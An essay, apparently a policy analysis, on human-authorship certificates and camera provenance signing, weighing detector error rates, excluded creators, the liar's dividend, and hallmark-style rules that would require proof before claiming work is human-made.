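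Verify My Writing gives customers a score, so someone with an AI manuscript could revise it and pay for another scan, at up to $90 a time, until it scores 95. ProudlyHuman tells applicants only whether they passed. It also compares the published version with the one it examined, which stops people from getting a certificate for one text and printing it on another. Assay offices need the same defence against transposition, in which a hallmark is moved from one item to another.

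ProudlyHuman still has few ways to detect a successful forgery. Its founder, Alan Finkel, a former Chief Scientist of Australia, told the Reuters Institute that complaints from the public are "really the only way we would know". The company talks to the person who complained before acting, so that scammers can't use complaints to destroy somebody's reputation.

Even when genuine work is marked, a rival can remove the mark. Suppose a news photographer's phone signs her picture of a flood, and the official responsible for the flood defences reposts a screenshot, which carries no signature. Today this achieves nothing, because viewers don't generally distrust unsigned pictures. If they treated unsigned pictures as unverified, the official could cast doubt on a true photograph without forging anything or lying. Platforms that discard metadata would accidentally do the same to the work of thousands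 of honest people.

### People who can't sign

At present, a missing certificate is very weak evidence that a book contains AI text. Suppose 250 of 1,000 nonfiction books contain AI text, the low end of Friedman's estimate. If ten of the 750 human-written books have certificates and none of the others do, an uncertified book has a 25.3% chance of containing AI text, compared with 25% for all the books. If 675 of the 750 had certificates, the chance would be 77%, and it would be reasonable to doubt uncertified books, though 75 of them would be human-written.

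Those 75 would not be a random sample, because the American programme covers books published in the United States and the British and Canadian ones are for members of their unions. A novelist published only in Nairobi would need an American publisher to qualify for the first, or membership of a foreign union to qualify for the others. Alliance Lab's *Labelling Human Work in the Face of the AI Flow* (2026) summarises an article by Slobodan Kovrlija of DiploFoundation that raises this concern for the Global South, where creators may have to meet standards set elsewhere without equal access to the means of verification.

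Supporters can reply that access improves with time. The Society of Authors wants to open its scheme to non-members and is encouraging sister organisations to launch national versions. Web encryption offers a hopeful precedent. For years browsers showed a padlock on encrypted sites and nothing on the others. In July 2018, Chrome began to mark every unencrypted site "Not secure". By then most page loads were encrypted and any site owner could get a free certificate within minutes, so the new default pushed owners to act without shutting many out.

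A site owner whose visitors see a browser security warning can install a certificate that afternoon, but a picture taken on an old phone can never get a signature from the moment of capture. Even if every new phone signed its pictures from 2028, people would keep using the old ones for years, and poorer people would probably use them longest.

The other group at risk is people who could sign their work but are afraid to. WITNESS, an organisation that helps people document human rights abuses on video, warned in 2019, before C2PA existed, that tools for proving authenticity could expose those who film abuses, and that people who couldn't or wouldn't use them might not be believed. It later joined C2PA and worked on the standard's possible harms. WITNESS argues for keeping provenance optional, but people who need their video to be believed would have little real choice if unsigned video were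 discounted by default.

The usual answer is that a record needn't identify anyone. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told the Reuters Institute that a Pixel leaves out location and personal data and records only that a device captured the image. This protects the person filming reasonably well, as long as nobody can link the signing certificate to the phone. But a record with no time or place can't show that a video of a beating comes from this week's protest. A fuller record would prove more, but it might lead the police to the witness.

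C2PA's documents don't support the stricter default. Its guiding principles state that the specifications should establish only whether provenance data is valid and attached to the right file, not whether it is good or bad. The standard also doesn't protect its records from removal, so a missing record is hardly a warning sign.

### Writers wrongly accused

A default of suspicion would affect writers who already face accusations. In March 2026 the publisher Hachette withdrew Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* over suspected AI use. Ballard denied having used AI herself. Waring (2026), in *Should we label books as written by humans?*, cites the case as a reason for certificates, which might guard against similar ones. Certificates would help only partly, because an author can declare only whether she knowingly used AI, and people who distrust her will distrust the declaration too.

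Degen writes that much of the early effort to expose cheats has targeted emerging writers of colour who have won prizes or contracts. He offers no figures, but AI detectors have had a poor record with non-native English speakers. In 2023 Stanford researchers ran 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers through seven detectors of the time, which on average flagged 61% of them as AI-written.

Detectors have improved a lot since then. In a 2025 evaluation by the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, Pangram could wrongly flag no more than one in 200 human-written texts and still catch AI text accurately. The company claims 99.98% accuracy. Whether a small error rate is tolerable depends on how common AI use is among the people being tested. Suppose a critic checks 1,000 prize-nominated books, ten of which contain substantial AI text, with a tool that catches 95% of AI books and wrongly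 flags 0.5% of the others. The critic will find nine or ten real cases and wrongly accuse about five authors, so one accusation in three will be false. If 100 of the books contained AI text, about one accusation in twenty would be false.

Detectors for pictures are much less reliable, so a platform that asked unsigned photographers to pass one would be rejecting real pictures all day.

The Guild refuses to use detectors for this reason, and accepts that some false books will get through. ProudlyHuman does use them, but Finkel says it tells unsuccessful applicants only that it couldn't confirm that the work was human, since a genuine piece might fail for the wrong reasons. "Unverified" ought to mean only that human authorship wasn't confirmed, but readers may understand it differently. In a comment that Friedman quotes, one author asked whether, if a shop had a few certified books, the lack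 of certification on the rest would "mean they were created by AI".

The certificates may also not be worth much to certified authors. Friedman knows of no study showing that readers pay more for certified books, and says publishers don't seem eager to certify. She suspects that having to advertise that one is human is a sign of weakness. Her copyeditor, who reads a lot of fiction on Kindle Unlimited, disagrees and would value a reliable signal. If Friedman is right, few people will bother to forge a seal, but few will get one either, so readers will still learn nothing from its absence.

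### The liar's dividend

Distrust of unmarked recordings would also increase the liar's dividend, the advantage liars gain when they can dismiss real recordings as fake. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, who named it in 2019, argued that it grows as the public learns that convincing fakes exist.

The best evidence on its size comes from the political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, who ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real scandals involving politicians and then saw invented responses from them. Some responses suggested that nobody can tell what is true any more, while others rallied supporters by blaming opponents for spreading falsehoods. Both kinds raised support for the politician among people of different parties, and both worked better than apologising or staying silent.

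Both worked against written reports but largely failed when participants saw video of the scandal. General trust in the media didn't fall. The reassuring result for video depends on people believing what they see, and the experiments were run before realistic AI video became widespread in 2025. The dividend on video has probably grown since, though these data can't show by how much.

The excuse is also used outside surveys. In August 2024, Donald Trump claimed that AI had created a photograph of a large crowd greeting Kamala Harris's plane at an airport in Detroit. Thousands of people had been there and many had filmed it, so journalists could refute the claim within hours. A lone witness to a police beating would not have that corroboration.

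Advocates of signing argue that it would shrink the liar's dividend, because a politician can't easily dismiss a recording with a valid camera record. That is true of recordings that have one, but an official default of "unverified" would give the politician a respectable argument against all the others. Instead of alleging a deepfake, which invites a request for evidence, he could point out that the recording has no signature. Germani and Spitale would rather base trust on verifiable context and the publisher's accountability. Newsrooms can do that for an important video, but not for everything in a feed.

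### Doubt only where a mark was to be expected

A rule could limit suspicion to cases where a genuine item would normally carry a mark. Email authentication can work this way. A domain owner such as a bank can publish a policy that its messages always pass certain authentication checks, and tell other mail systems to reject or quarantine any that don't. Receivers then distrust unauthenticated messages that appear to come from the bank, but not unauthenticated mail in general.

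News agencies could do the same. If the BBC announced that it signs every picture it publishes, a platform could flag an unsigned picture that bore the BBC's logo. The platform would first have to stop discarding metadata, or look up the original by its fingerprint, to avoid flagging the BBC's own pictures. Anyone who had not made such an announcement would be no worse off.

The rule does little beyond protecting the names of those who sign their work. A forger can still post a fake picture of a flood as the work of a passer-by with an old phone, without mentioning the BBC. China's "suspected" label addresses that case, but it relies on detecting traces of AI in the content, so detector errors are again a problem.

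### Doubt only when the stakes are high

Platforms could instead demand proof only for content where a fake would do serious damage, such as pictures of disasters or of candidates in the last days of an election. This would inconvenience fewer people and cover the categories where unmarked fakes are likely to be most concentrated.

High-stakes categories are also the ones in which anonymous witnesses matter most, and a delay can be as bad as a refusal. A flood warning held back for two hours of checking could come too late to help. A milder rule would leave unmarked pictures in these categories up with a notice that nobody has yet confirmed them, and send the fast-spreading ones to people who can look for other footage of the same place. Photographers would then face a few hours of doubt rather than removal. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as high-stakes, and a government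 with that power could use it to restrict videos of its own police.

Treating unmarked work as unverified is easier to defend where a gatekeeper already exists. A literary prize, an examiner or an employer can ask for drafts and talk to the person who wrote them, and the applicant has agreed to the process. ProudlyHuman already certifies students' essays and job applications. Friedman criticised the Nebula Awards, the American science fiction prizes, for adopting a strict ban on AI without using third-party detection tools to enforce it. An interview about the drafts would suit a shortlist of six better than a detector would.

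### No claim without proof

The remaining option is to copy the hallmarking law, under which a trader may sell an unmarked spoon but not describe it as silver. Publishers could sell any book without comment but would need evidence to print "written by a human" on the cover, just as sellers of prints would need proof to call them hand-painted. Unmarked work would carry no presumption either way, so the Nairobi novelist and the anonymous witness would lose nothing.

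The Authors Guild's trademark already does this for one logo, but it doesn't cover claims made in plain words. A commenter on Friedman's article says she tells people on social media that her independently published books are 100% her own work, and no licence governs that claim. General consumer law covers some of these claims. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it, and an author's dated drafts might provide one.

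Proof is harder to define for writing than it was for silver, because writing can't be assayed. If a signed declaration were enough, the rule would add only the threat of liability to what people already say. If the law required an audit, the honest commenter would have to pay for one or stop telling the truth about her books. The Leiden Law Blog points out that any such procedure also needs an agreed definition of human creativity. The three Human Authored programmes haven't agreed on outlining.

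A sensible compromise would match the proof required to the claim. An author describing her own work could rely on a declaration and her drafts, while a company selling thousands of prints as hand-painted would need records from each painter. Someone selling unedited AI images could no longer safely call them hand-painted, but could still sell them without saying how they were made.

The rule works better for goods than for news. A fake photograph of a flooded station misleads viewers by looking real, without any written claim that a regulator could ask its maker to prove.
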